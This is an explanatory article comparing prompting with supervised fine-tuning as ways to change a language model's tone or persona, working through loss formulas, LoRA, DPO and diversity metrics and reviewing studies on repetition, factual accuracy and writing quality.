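# Prompting versus fine-tuning as ways to change how a language model behaves: costs in output quality, repetition and factual accuracy

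## What do prompting and fine-tuning each change in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Two common ways to change its behavior, such as its tone or format, are prompting and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Prompting changes the text that goes into the model, and SFT trains the model further on pairs of prompts and desired answers. Both often work, but both can also make the model repeat phrases, give answers that all resemble each other, or get facts wrong. These problems have different causes because prompting changes only the model's input, while SFT changes the model itself.

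### Input and weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text x, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This probability is usually written p_θ(y | x), where y is a candidate token and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Each added token becomes part of the input for later ones, so an odd early choice can affect the rest of the answer.

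Prompting changes the input x and leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged. Its effect lasts only while the added text is in the input, so a developer who wants the same behaviour in every conversation has to send that text each time. Fine-tuning changes θ, which the model uses for every input, including those nobody had in mind when preparing the training examples.

*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025) pairs the question "What is the capital of France?" with the instruction "Answer the following question expressing disgust" to try to give a chatbot's answers an emotional tone. A simplified version of this example shows how prompting and fine-tuning differ. It assumes that only four words could open the answer, and its probabilities are invented.

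| First word of the answer | Question alone | Instruction added | Question alone, after four training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| It | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Ugh | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The instruction makes "Ugh" the likeliest opening without touching a single weight. Training gets to the same 0.65 by another road: four steps on one example, the question paired with an answer that begins "Ugh". Each step lowers a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's word. At the start that is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. Before it has probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each token, and Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, derive how the loss changes with each score: the slope is p − q, where p is the token's current probability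 and q is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. A training step thus pushes every rival down in proportion to its probability and pushes "Ugh" up by whatever it still lacks. With a step size of 1, applied straight to the scores, "Ugh" climbs from 0.02 to 0.08, 0.24, 0.47 and 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.43. (Real training moves the weights, and the scores follow from those.)

If we delete the instruction, the prompted model returns exactly to its old probabilities, while the fine-tuned model keeps its new ones. If we ask for the capital of Spain instead, again with no instruction, the fine-tuned model will probably lean towards "Ugh" there too, though the single example about France doesn't determine by how much. Training is usually meant to spill over like this, so that nobody has to write an example for every capital, but the same spill-over also causes unwanted changes.

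### Kinds of prompt

An instruction, like the one about disgust, is the simplest kind of prompt. A system prompt contains standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", that come before the conversation, usually from the developer. Few-shot prompting puts example questions with answers before the real question so that the model will respond in the same way. Researchers also call this in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change. Sahler and Jentzsch tried few-shot prompts with five to sixty examples.

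Before the model runs, a template joins all parts of the prompt into one sequence of tokens and inserts markers to show where the system text, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. The system prompt therefore enters the model the same way as the user's message. If it has more influence, that is because earlier training taught the model to treat text in that position differently.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

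SFT starts with pairs of prompts and example answers. Sahler and Jentzsch trained on 96 pairs, while Klypa and Cherednichenko used Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers. For each pair, the training code feeds in the prompt followed by the example answer and measures the probability the model gave to the next token at every position. In this method, called teacher forcing, the input at each position is the example's text up to that point, not the model's own output.

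The standard loss is cross-entropy, and in SFT it normally covers the answer only:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)), summed over the tokens y_t of the answer.

If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, its loss is 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 4.71, and most of that comes from the improbable first token. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this loss as a sum over the whole sequence, with a multiplier of 1 for answer tokens and 0 for the rest. The code in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) labels every position in the prompt −100, a value that the loss function skips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the prompt is left out because a model should learn to respond to questions, and a loss on the prompt would waste training signal and might lead the model to memorise prompts. The prompt still affects the loss, because the probability of each answer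 token depends on it. Giving probability to an equally good answer in different words does not reduce the loss, which is one way fine-tuning narrows the variety of a model's output.

An epoch is one pass through all the examples. *Safety Mid-Training* reports three epochs on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with 64 examples per update and a peak learning rate (the size of the steps) of 0.00002. Klypa and Cherednichenko ran one epoch with a learning rate of 0.0002. Each additional epoch adjusts the weights toward the same answers again, as repeating the one example did in the toy case.

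Klypa and Cherednichenko could take such large steps because they trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction beside it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304. B starts at zero, so at the first training step the model behaves exactly as it did before. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 with r = 4, the file they had to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

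LoRA makes fine-tuning less permanent, and so more like prompting in that respect. An operator can subtract the update BA from the weights to restore the original model, or keep many such updates on one server and choose among them for each request. While an update is in use, though, it acts on every token of every input, as any change to the weights does.

LoRA is mostly a fair substitute for full fine-tuning in experiments, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The two did equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, though LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times higher. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the capacity of its small matrices, and when it was applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done. The supervised runs measured loss rather than evaluating the text the models wrote, so two models with the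 same loss could still differ in how often they repeat themselves or get facts wrong.

### Temperature

One more setting, the sampling temperature T, changes the probabilities before the software draws a token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so T = 1 changes nothing. In the toy question with no instruction, setting T to 0.5 raises "The" from 0.60 to 0.79 and lowers "Ugh" from 0.02 to about 0.001, while setting T to 2 lowers "The" to 0.44 and raises "Ugh" to 0.08. At a setting of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Many experiments add nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to some threshold and drops the rest. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.9 would keep "The" and "Paris" and drop "Ugh".

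Temperature can hide or exaggerate the effect of a prompt or of training. Suppose an instruction raises the probability that an answer opens with "Ugh" from 0.02 to 0.30, while "The" stays ahead at 0.40. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word, every answer would still open with "The". If the instruction raised "Ugh" slightly above "The", every answer would open with "Ugh" instead. Sahler and Jentzsch worked at temperature zero, which makes results easy to reproduce but rules out measuring how answers to the same prompt differ, because in principle there is only one answer. For their tests of writing, Klypa and Cherednichenko drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1.

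### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token of a huge body of text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of news and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the basic habit of answering, and that developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token.

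Most people who write prompts write them for instruction-tuned models, so the model used for the "prompting only" side of a typical experiment has already had a great deal of fine-tuning. The experiment therefore compares prompting with *additional* fine-tuning. Sahler and Jentzsch also included their best plain instruction in both the training examples and the tests of the fine-tuned model, so their fine-tuning result reflects a prompt plus training.

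Earlier training can also make the effect of SFT harder to isolate. Klypa and Cherednichenko wanted to see what SFT does to an untouched model, but one of their starting models, Qwen-3-8B, kept trying to reason step by step even without an instruction template. They attributed this to its previous post-training and gave more weight to models that had only been pretrained. That is the right choice for this purpose, but a developer deciding what to do with an existing chatbot learns more from experiments that start with an instruction-tuned model, even though earlier training confounds the results.

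### Measuring repetition and diversity

Repetition means that the same words recur within one response or habitually across responses. Diversity means how much separate responses to the same prompt differ. Distinct-n, the most common measure, is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It can be used to measure either repetition or diversity, which often causes confusion.

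One of Sahler and Jentzsch's fine-tuned responses contained the words "it can get infected, it can get burned, it can get cut". Six of these twelve words are different (it, can, get, infected, burned, cut), so Distinct-1 is 6/12, or 0.50. The twelve words form eleven neighbouring pairs. "It can" and "can get" each occur three times, which leaves seven different pairs and a Distinct-2 of 7/11, or 0.64. Li, Galley and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), divided both counts by the number of words. That would make the second figure 7/12, though the difference between the two methods becomes negligible in a long text.

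It matters far more whether one computes the score within each response or over all responses pooled together. If ten answers each consist of the word "Paris", each has a perfect Distinct-1 of 1, but pooled they have one different word among ten, a score of 0.1. Li and colleagues pooled the replies to some two thousand messages, so their scores, which go as low as 0.006, are not comparable with the scores of around 0.8 that Sahler and Jentzsch report.

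Length distorts the score as well. The first four words of the fragment above have a Distinct-1 of 1, the first eight have 0.63 and all twelve have 0.50. Even good prose drifts downwards like this, because words such as "the" and "of" keep coming back. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction. Instead of dividing the N different words by the total C, they divide by the number of different words that C random draws from a vocabulary of size V would be expected to give:

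EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Across ten dialogue systems, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) raised the rank correlation with people's diversity ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Those were pooled scores for replies of about ten words. The correction has almost no effect on a single response. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used in their illustration, 256 random draws would give about 255 different words, so EAD and Distinct-1 would be nearly equal. Cutting all texts to the same length is a cruder but safer remedy. *SPA* (2026) drops texts of fewer than 100 words and cuts the others to exactly 100 before measuring them.

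A rise in Distinct-1 alone is weak evidence of richer language, because very short answers can raise it. A one-word answer has a Distinct-1 of 1, the best possible, but contains no word pairs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the answer's Distinct-2 is 0. Suppose three answers in ten shrink to one word and the other seven score 0.80 on Distinct-1 and 0.98 on Distinct-2. The average Distinct-1 rises to 0.86 while the average Distinct-2 falls to 0.69. In Sahler and Jentzsch's tests, a prompt that asked the model to explain its reasoning had the highest Distinct-1 of all their methods, largely because many of its factual answers were a single word.

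Diversity between responses is usually measured with Self-BLEU, introduced in *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018). BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, rates how many of a text's words and phrases also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against all the others to the same prompt and averages the results. Identical responses score 1 (or 100, on the scale that some papers use), and a higher score means less diversity. Because Self-BLEU only matches words, it treats two paraphrases of one idea as different and nonsense as diverse. With one experimental training loss, Klypa and Cherednichenko got Self-BLEU down to 3.7 out of 100 on a story task, but the quality score was 2.5 out of 5, against 4.8 with ordinary cross-entropy. They also used a benchmark whose own measure, called Distinct but unrelated to Distinct-n, relies on a trained classifier to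 decide which answers differ in meaning.

### Judging quality and correctness

None of these counts measures how good a text is, so researchers ask people or, more cheaply, another language model to rate it. The two kinds of rating can differ widely. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, without telling the raters which was which. For creativity, the human raters gave the machine stories 3.27 out of 5 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model judge gave every machine story a 5 for creativity, fluency and effectiveness. Its scores for the human stories did vary, but their rank agreement with people's scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Most of the automatic counts' correlations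 with the human ratings, including EAD's, were also weak, between −0.2 and 0.2.

Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge on one kind of writing, and a judge with a narrower task, such as spotting incoherence, may do better. But a judge that gives full marks to all machine text cannot rank a prompted model against a fine-tuned one, so its finding of "no difference in quality" is weak evidence that they are equally good. Human ratings are more trustworthy here, although they are expensive and subjective.

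Factual correctness can be scored by comparing answers with a reference, but a single score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from non-answers. In one of the prompted answers that Sahler and Jentzsch marked as failures, the chatbot said it was sad that it didn't know the chemical formula for table salt. It expressed the emotion by not answering, rather than giving a wrong formula. Their fine-tuned model did the same on some questions, and on another it got the name of the world's longest river wrong.

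Refusals and false answers affect the person asking differently. Someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, while someone who gets a false answer stated as fact (a hallucination) may act on it. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. If two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but one declines the other ten and the other answers them falsely, both have an accuracy of 0.90. The causes may also differ. Prompting a model to sound sad can produce refusals without any loss of knowledge, whereas a false answer may mean that training has disrupted the model's knowledge. Tests of either method therefore need separate counts of correct answers, refusals and false answers.

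## Which gives better text when both are tried on the same task?

Researchers who tried both methods on the same task have reached opposite conclusions. Sahler and Jentzsch, who counted repetition and failed answers, got clearly better text by prompting. Fine-tuning gave better results in four other comparisons, but three of those mainly measured how closely the model matched a style or persona, and the fourth used strings of meaningless symbols. The experiments also differed in how easily a prompt could describe the goal, who wrote the training answers, and the number and variety of those answers. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, though none of the five experiments tests them all.

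### Emotional answers from gpt-3.5-turbo

Sahler and Jentzsch tested ways to make gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, answer questions with anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. For each method, they asked 40 factual questions and 40 opinion questions once per emotion, which gave 480 answers. A separate classifier then predicted the emotion of each answer.

Their emotion score measures how well these guesses match the emotions they had requested. Suppose the classifier labels 75 answers as disgusted, and 60 of those come from the 80 requests for disgust. Its precision is 60/75, or 0.80, and its recall is 60/80, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / (0.80 + 0.75), or 0.77. The emotion score is the average F1 score over the six emotions.

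They tried more than twenty prompts and kept the best of each type. The best few-shot prompt contained six worked examples, one for each emotion, all written by the same person. They fine-tuned on 96 human-written answers and tested the resulting model with the best plain instruction still in the prompt.

| Method | Emotion score | Correctness | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion requested | – | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.974 |
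| Best plain instruction | 0.739 | 0.975 | 0.818 | 0.981 |
| Best few-shot prompt | 0.785 | 0.975 | 0.762 | 0.969 |
| Fine-tuning plus the plain instruction | 0.743 | 0.904 | 0.607 | 0.781 |

The few-shot prompt has the highest emotion score, but comparing the plain instruction with and without fine-tuning best isolates the effect of training. In this experiment, fine-tuning barely raised the emotion score (from 0.739 to 0.743) but substantially lowered Distinct-2 (by 0.2) and correctness (by 0.07).

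The few-shot prompt's lead over fine-tuning on emotion is less certain than the scores suggest, because picking the highest-scoring of many prompts favours those that happened to suit these 80 questions. The score also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. Using six examples by a different person, answering a different question, lowered it to 0.645, and a prompt with all the human-written examples scored 0.742, level with the fine-tuned model. A developer who wrote only one few-shot prompt could easily have scored below fine-tuning on this measure.

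The difference in text quality is harder to explain away. In early trials the fine-tuned model repeated itself so much that Sahler and Jentzsch limited its answers to 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 words. The limit shortened the loops but didn't prevent them, and some answers still repeated whole stretches, such as "I am so angry that I can't remember it", or listed near-identical clauses. Without the limit, longer answers would probably have lowered the model's Distinct-n scores even further. Its scores also varied more from answer to answer, so some answers were much worse than the averages suggest.

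The correctness scores cover only the factual questions, so each method has 240 answers. Of these, 234 passed with the few-shot prompt and 217 with the fine-tuned model. Refusals count as errors. Sahler and Jentzsch report that the prompted model's 6 failures were all refusals, while the fine-tuned model's 23 included both refusals and other errors, so its 17 extra failures don't necessarily mean 17 more false answers.

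Those 17 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the 240 answers come from only 40 questions. If the model has lost a fact, it will probably get it wrong under several emotions, and three questions that failed under all six would be enough to produce the whole gap. The gap is somewhere between about 1.3 and 3.3 standard errors, depending on how closely the six answers to each question are related. The higher figure assumes that all 240 answers are independent, and is far too large to put down to chance. The lower figure assumes that the six answers always pass or fail together, which leaves only 40 independent results per method, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

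Sahler and Jentzsch blame the fine-tuned model's poor text on a lack of varied training data and expect that a better dataset could improve it considerably. Their result shows that fine-tuning on about a hundred examples can produce poor text, but it comes from one old model, and no human readers rated the answers.

### When a prompt can't describe the target

Emotions are easy to prompt for. The single word "disgust" was enough to get the style from gpt-3.5-turbo, which had already seen the word and a great deal of disgusted writing during training. A novelist's voice is much harder to put into an instruction, and fine-tuning did far better at reproducing it.

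In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

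The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the copy would later have to imitate out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared machine passages with human ones without knowing which were which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 favours the machine.

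| Readers and question | Prompted models, odds ratio | Machine passage chosen | Fine-tuned model, odds ratio | Machine passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the machine passage 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, so the ratio between them is about 8. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers preferred the machine passage in about three out of four comparisons, not eight out of nine. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this calculation. For quality as judged by trained writers,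 the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 3.02, or from about 52% to 63% of choices, so the fine-tuned model's lead over human writers is modest.

Fine-tuning has a large lead over prompting, at least among the trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) uses the majority vote of three of these writers for each comparison. Human writing won 82.7% of the comparisons with prompted models, but fine-tuned models won 62% of their comparisons with human writing. General readers slightly preferred the prompted passages to the human ones for quality, so for that audience fine-tuning improved text that was already good enough.

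Clichés were part of the problem with prompting. Software for detecting machine text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers tended to reject prompted passages that the software rated as machine-like. The density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between those ratings and the writers' judgments before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. Tony Tulathimutte, one of the authors in the study, writes profane comedy, but GPT-4o's prompted writing was rather safe and polite by default. The fine-tuned copy picked up the coarser vocabulary. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that an author's habits of syntax "are not features one can specify in a prompt", because they come from choices made sentence by sentence.

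The prompt included 20 real excerpts as well as a description. But fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens on average, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from changing the weights and how much from showing the model more of the author's writing. The experiment also used three prompted models but only one fine-tuned model, and it compared the output of both kinds with human writing but not directly with each other.

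Fine-tuning sometimes produced ungrammatical or inconsistent text, so the researchers prompted GPT-4o to fix grammar, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies before readers judged the passages. They also generated a new passage when one copied the original or left out required content. Readers were therefore judging fine-tuning combined with prompted editing, which was meant to remove some of the defects that Sahler and Jentzsch had found. The result still matters to anyone who can add an editing step, but it doesn't show that the raw fine-tuned text was cleaner than prompted text. With only one passage per author, it also can't show whether the model would repeat the same patterns over a whole book.

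Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, compared with about $3 for the prompted version. At the rates the study paid, human writers would have charged $25,000 for the same number of words. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their figure leaves out the human work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

Some targets are easy to state and still hard to hit by prompting. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted short answers that would sound natural when read aloud. They counted an answer as conversational if it reached 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale:

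Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

With twelve words per sentence, an average of 1.7 syllables per word gives a readability score of 51, which fails, and an average of 1.4 gives 76, which passes. The system prompt for the models without fine-tuning asked for a conversational tone and named the scale and the required score. Only 29.4% of gpt-4o-mini's answers passed, 45.6% of gpt-4.1-mini's and 23.1% of those from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. After fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, all three passed about 97% of the time.

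Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Marquardt and Brule discarded any training answer that scored below 75 on the same scale, so fine-tuning taught the models to score well on it. A language model can't easily count syllables as it writes, so a target score is hard to request in a prompt. The scale also doesn't really measure how conversational an answer is. When asked about the advantage of a system for automatically testing and releasing software, the prompted gpt-4o-mini gave three short, clear sentences that scored 34, partly because of words such as "automates", "reliably" and "efficiently". The fine-tuned version began "So, think of it this way" and scored 75. Many listeners might prefer the fine-tuned answer, but Marquardt and Brule didn't ask any.

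The emotion experiment used the same reading-ease scale. With the same plain instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the score from about 74 to 88, but Sahler and Jentzsch listed simpler language as a drawback of fine-tuning. Whether a high score is good depends on what the developer wanted.

Marquardt and Brule checked whether the content had suffered by converting each answer and its reference answer into numerical vectors and measuring their similarity. Similarity rose slightly with training, for example from 0.85 to 0.87 for gpt-4o-mini. An off-topic answer would score low on this measure, but an answer with one wrong date would still score high. The reference answers were also in the target style, so matching that style could have raised the score. Marquardt and Brule work for Restack, which sells tools for deploying custom models, and they compared fine-tuning only with a system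 prompt. A prompt with a few sample answers would have been a fairer comparison, since that kind of prompt did best in the emotion experiment.

### Whose answers the model learns from

One of the strongest results in favour of fine-tuning comes from work on chatbot personas. The result is hard to interpret because a fine-tuned model can pick up the abilities of whoever wrote its training answers.

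In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, to three small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received these statements as a system prompt and answered questions in character. Each small model answered the same questions without a persona.

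These pairs were the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p₀ the model before training and p_θ the model being trained. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the ratios affect the loss. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.63. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the example answer, whereas DPO also uses a rejected answer, in this case the model's own bland reply.

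The newly trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned it on these for one epoch. Their results therefore reflect the combined effect of DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

They gave trained and prompted models the same 500 questions and asked GLM 4.5 Air which answer was more coherent, given the persona. They kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The trained model won 89.2% of the time for Llama, 93.4% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma. Gemma's figure has a standard error of 6.2 points, so its two versions may well have been equally coherent.

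The prompted models' main fault seems to have been exaggerating their personas. Maiya and colleagues remark that prompted Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models, and they think this is why it did comparatively well. A small model prompted with ten statements about its sarcasm can easily cram all ten into one reply. Training on many separate conversations better teaches it how much sarcasm a reply needs.

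Another explanation for some of the difference may be that GLM 4.5 Air, the larger model, is a better writer. The trained Llama had learned from GLM 4.5 Air's attempts at the persona, while the prompted Llama had to work it out by itself. Training each small model on its own prompted answers would have separated the two explanations. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, and may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The paper acknowledges the risk of circularity and suggests using human raters and other judges.

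The second stage of training offers some evidence that the gains don't come only from learning from a better writer. It used material from the small models themselves and still improved coherence. The fully trained models beat versions trained with DPO alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons. But the small models had already learned from GLM 4.5 Air in the first stage, and the same judge evaluated the results.

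Models also copy the style of the examples in a few-shot prompt. When Sahler and Jentzsch used examples written by an older Llama model, which were full of emojis and hashtags, gpt-3.5-turbo copied those too, and the emotion score dropped to 0.605. A developer can fix this by choosing different examples.

### Staying in character, and what happened to accuracy

Fine-tuned models were also harder to talk out of character in the persona experiment. Maiya and colleagues added one of eight instructions to their 500 questions, such as a request that the model drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They used a classifier to check whether the persona was still recognisable. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Trained models kept the persona more reliably on average, and the second stage of training improved them further.

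They also tested a conversation that started out of character. The original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next one. With DPO alone, the classifier's F1 score was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. With both stages it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The models trained with DPO alone reverted more easily to the bland tone of the first answer. This test did not include prompted models, so it shows what the second stage adds but does not directly compare training with prompting.

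This persistence suits a company whose chatbot must keep its tone whatever users type. But a prompted model that drops its persona on request is following the latest instruction, and a user tired of sarcasm may welcome that.

The researchers also ran three of the personas through five standard benchmarks and concluded that character training does not degrade capability, except with the harmful persona. That persona's training data deliberately included subtly wrong answers, so its lower scores were expected. But the results for Qwen don't fit this conclusion very well.

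| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| "Flourishing" persona | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| "Loving" persona | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people into repeating common misconceptions. Training Qwen on either of these well-meaning personas (the "flourishing" one puts the good of humanity first) lowered its score by about seven points. Each score has a standard error of 1.2, so the drop is about four standard errors of the difference, too large to dismiss as noise. The same training raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by more than ten points. The average over all five benchmarks rose slightly, from 61.3 to between 62 and 63, so the average alone doesn't show the fall in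 truthfulness.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed, which suggests that it hadn't simply forgotten facts. The other two models didn't follow the same pattern. Llama lost 3.0 points on TruthfulQA with one persona and 0.5 with the other, and Gemma gained a little with both. TruthfulQA also compares the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made answers, so it doesn't measure how many false statements Qwen would write in conversation. Maiya and colleagues didn't run the benchmarks on a model that had the persona in its prompt but hadn't been trained on it. If that model had also lost seven points, the cause would be the persona rather than the training.

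### How many examples, and how varied

The number of training examples alone can't explain why fine-tuning failed in one study and worked in another. Sahler and Jentzsch used 96 examples and got repetitive text with no real gain in emotion. Marquardt and Brule used only 100 and brought both OpenAI models above 90% on their conversational target.

The two sets of examples were very different. The emotion examples came from a pool of 120, which six people had written in answer to just 20 questions. The training set covered six emotions, with about 16 examples each. The conversational examples all taught one style, and each had its own question, drawn from a random Wikipedia passage. Marquardt and Brule threw out any question that closely resembled an earlier one. When style is all the answers have in common, the model is most likely to learn the style, but when the same few questions recur,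 it can just as easily learn particular phrases. This seems a likely explanation for the different outcomes, but the evidence is indirect. Marquardt and Brule did not measure repetition, and answers of one to four sentences leave little room for a loop to develop.

Training settings mattered as much as data for the smallest model. With 100 examples, Llama 3.2 1B reached the conversational target in 23.2% of its answers under one combination of settings and in 95.0% under another with a learning rate ten times as high. Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90% with 100 examples. But in their detailed results, none of the nine runs that kept the model's weights at the usual 16-bit precision got above 51.1%. Someone who tries fine-tuning once and sees no effect may have picked the wrong learning rate.

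More data doesn't always help, either. Chakrabarty and colleagues had two books to train on for Tulathimutte and 22 for Haruki Murakami, and across their 30 authors the size of the training set had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the result. Two books still contain far more text than 96 short answers, but beyond some point the model seems to learn little more about an author's voice from additional pages.

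A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using 18 base models and invented languages whose strings of symbols are generated by a grammar. In one grammar, one unit becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and larger units combine such pieces in a fixed set of orders. The researchers either trained a model on sample strings or placed the same strings in its prompt, with no instructions in either case.

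They then took new, correct strings and made an incorrect version of each by changing one symbol. A model that has learned the grammar should give the correct strings a higher probability. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, and always ranking correct strings above incorrect ones scores 1.

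With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Few-shot prompting scored lower in most models, and the gap widened as the number of examples grew. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5. Repeating the examples in the prompt made performance worse, whereas fine-tuning could go over the same examples up to 50 times. The choice of symbols also affected prompting much more than fine-tuning, and few-shot performance was worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining.

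Fine-tuning no longer did better than prompting when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered language. Both methods worked fairly well when the change was slight and badly when it was larger. On a natural-language dataset, though, fine-tuning still did better, even on unfamiliar material. The researchers trust that result less, because public datasets may have been in the models' pretraining data and because the difference between two natural-language tasks can't be measured exactly.

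They also suggest why earlier studies contradicted each other. Some that favoured fine-tuning had compared models of different sizes or given the two methods different numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for as little as one epoch, too short to reach fine-tuning's full performance, or had tested narrow tasks.

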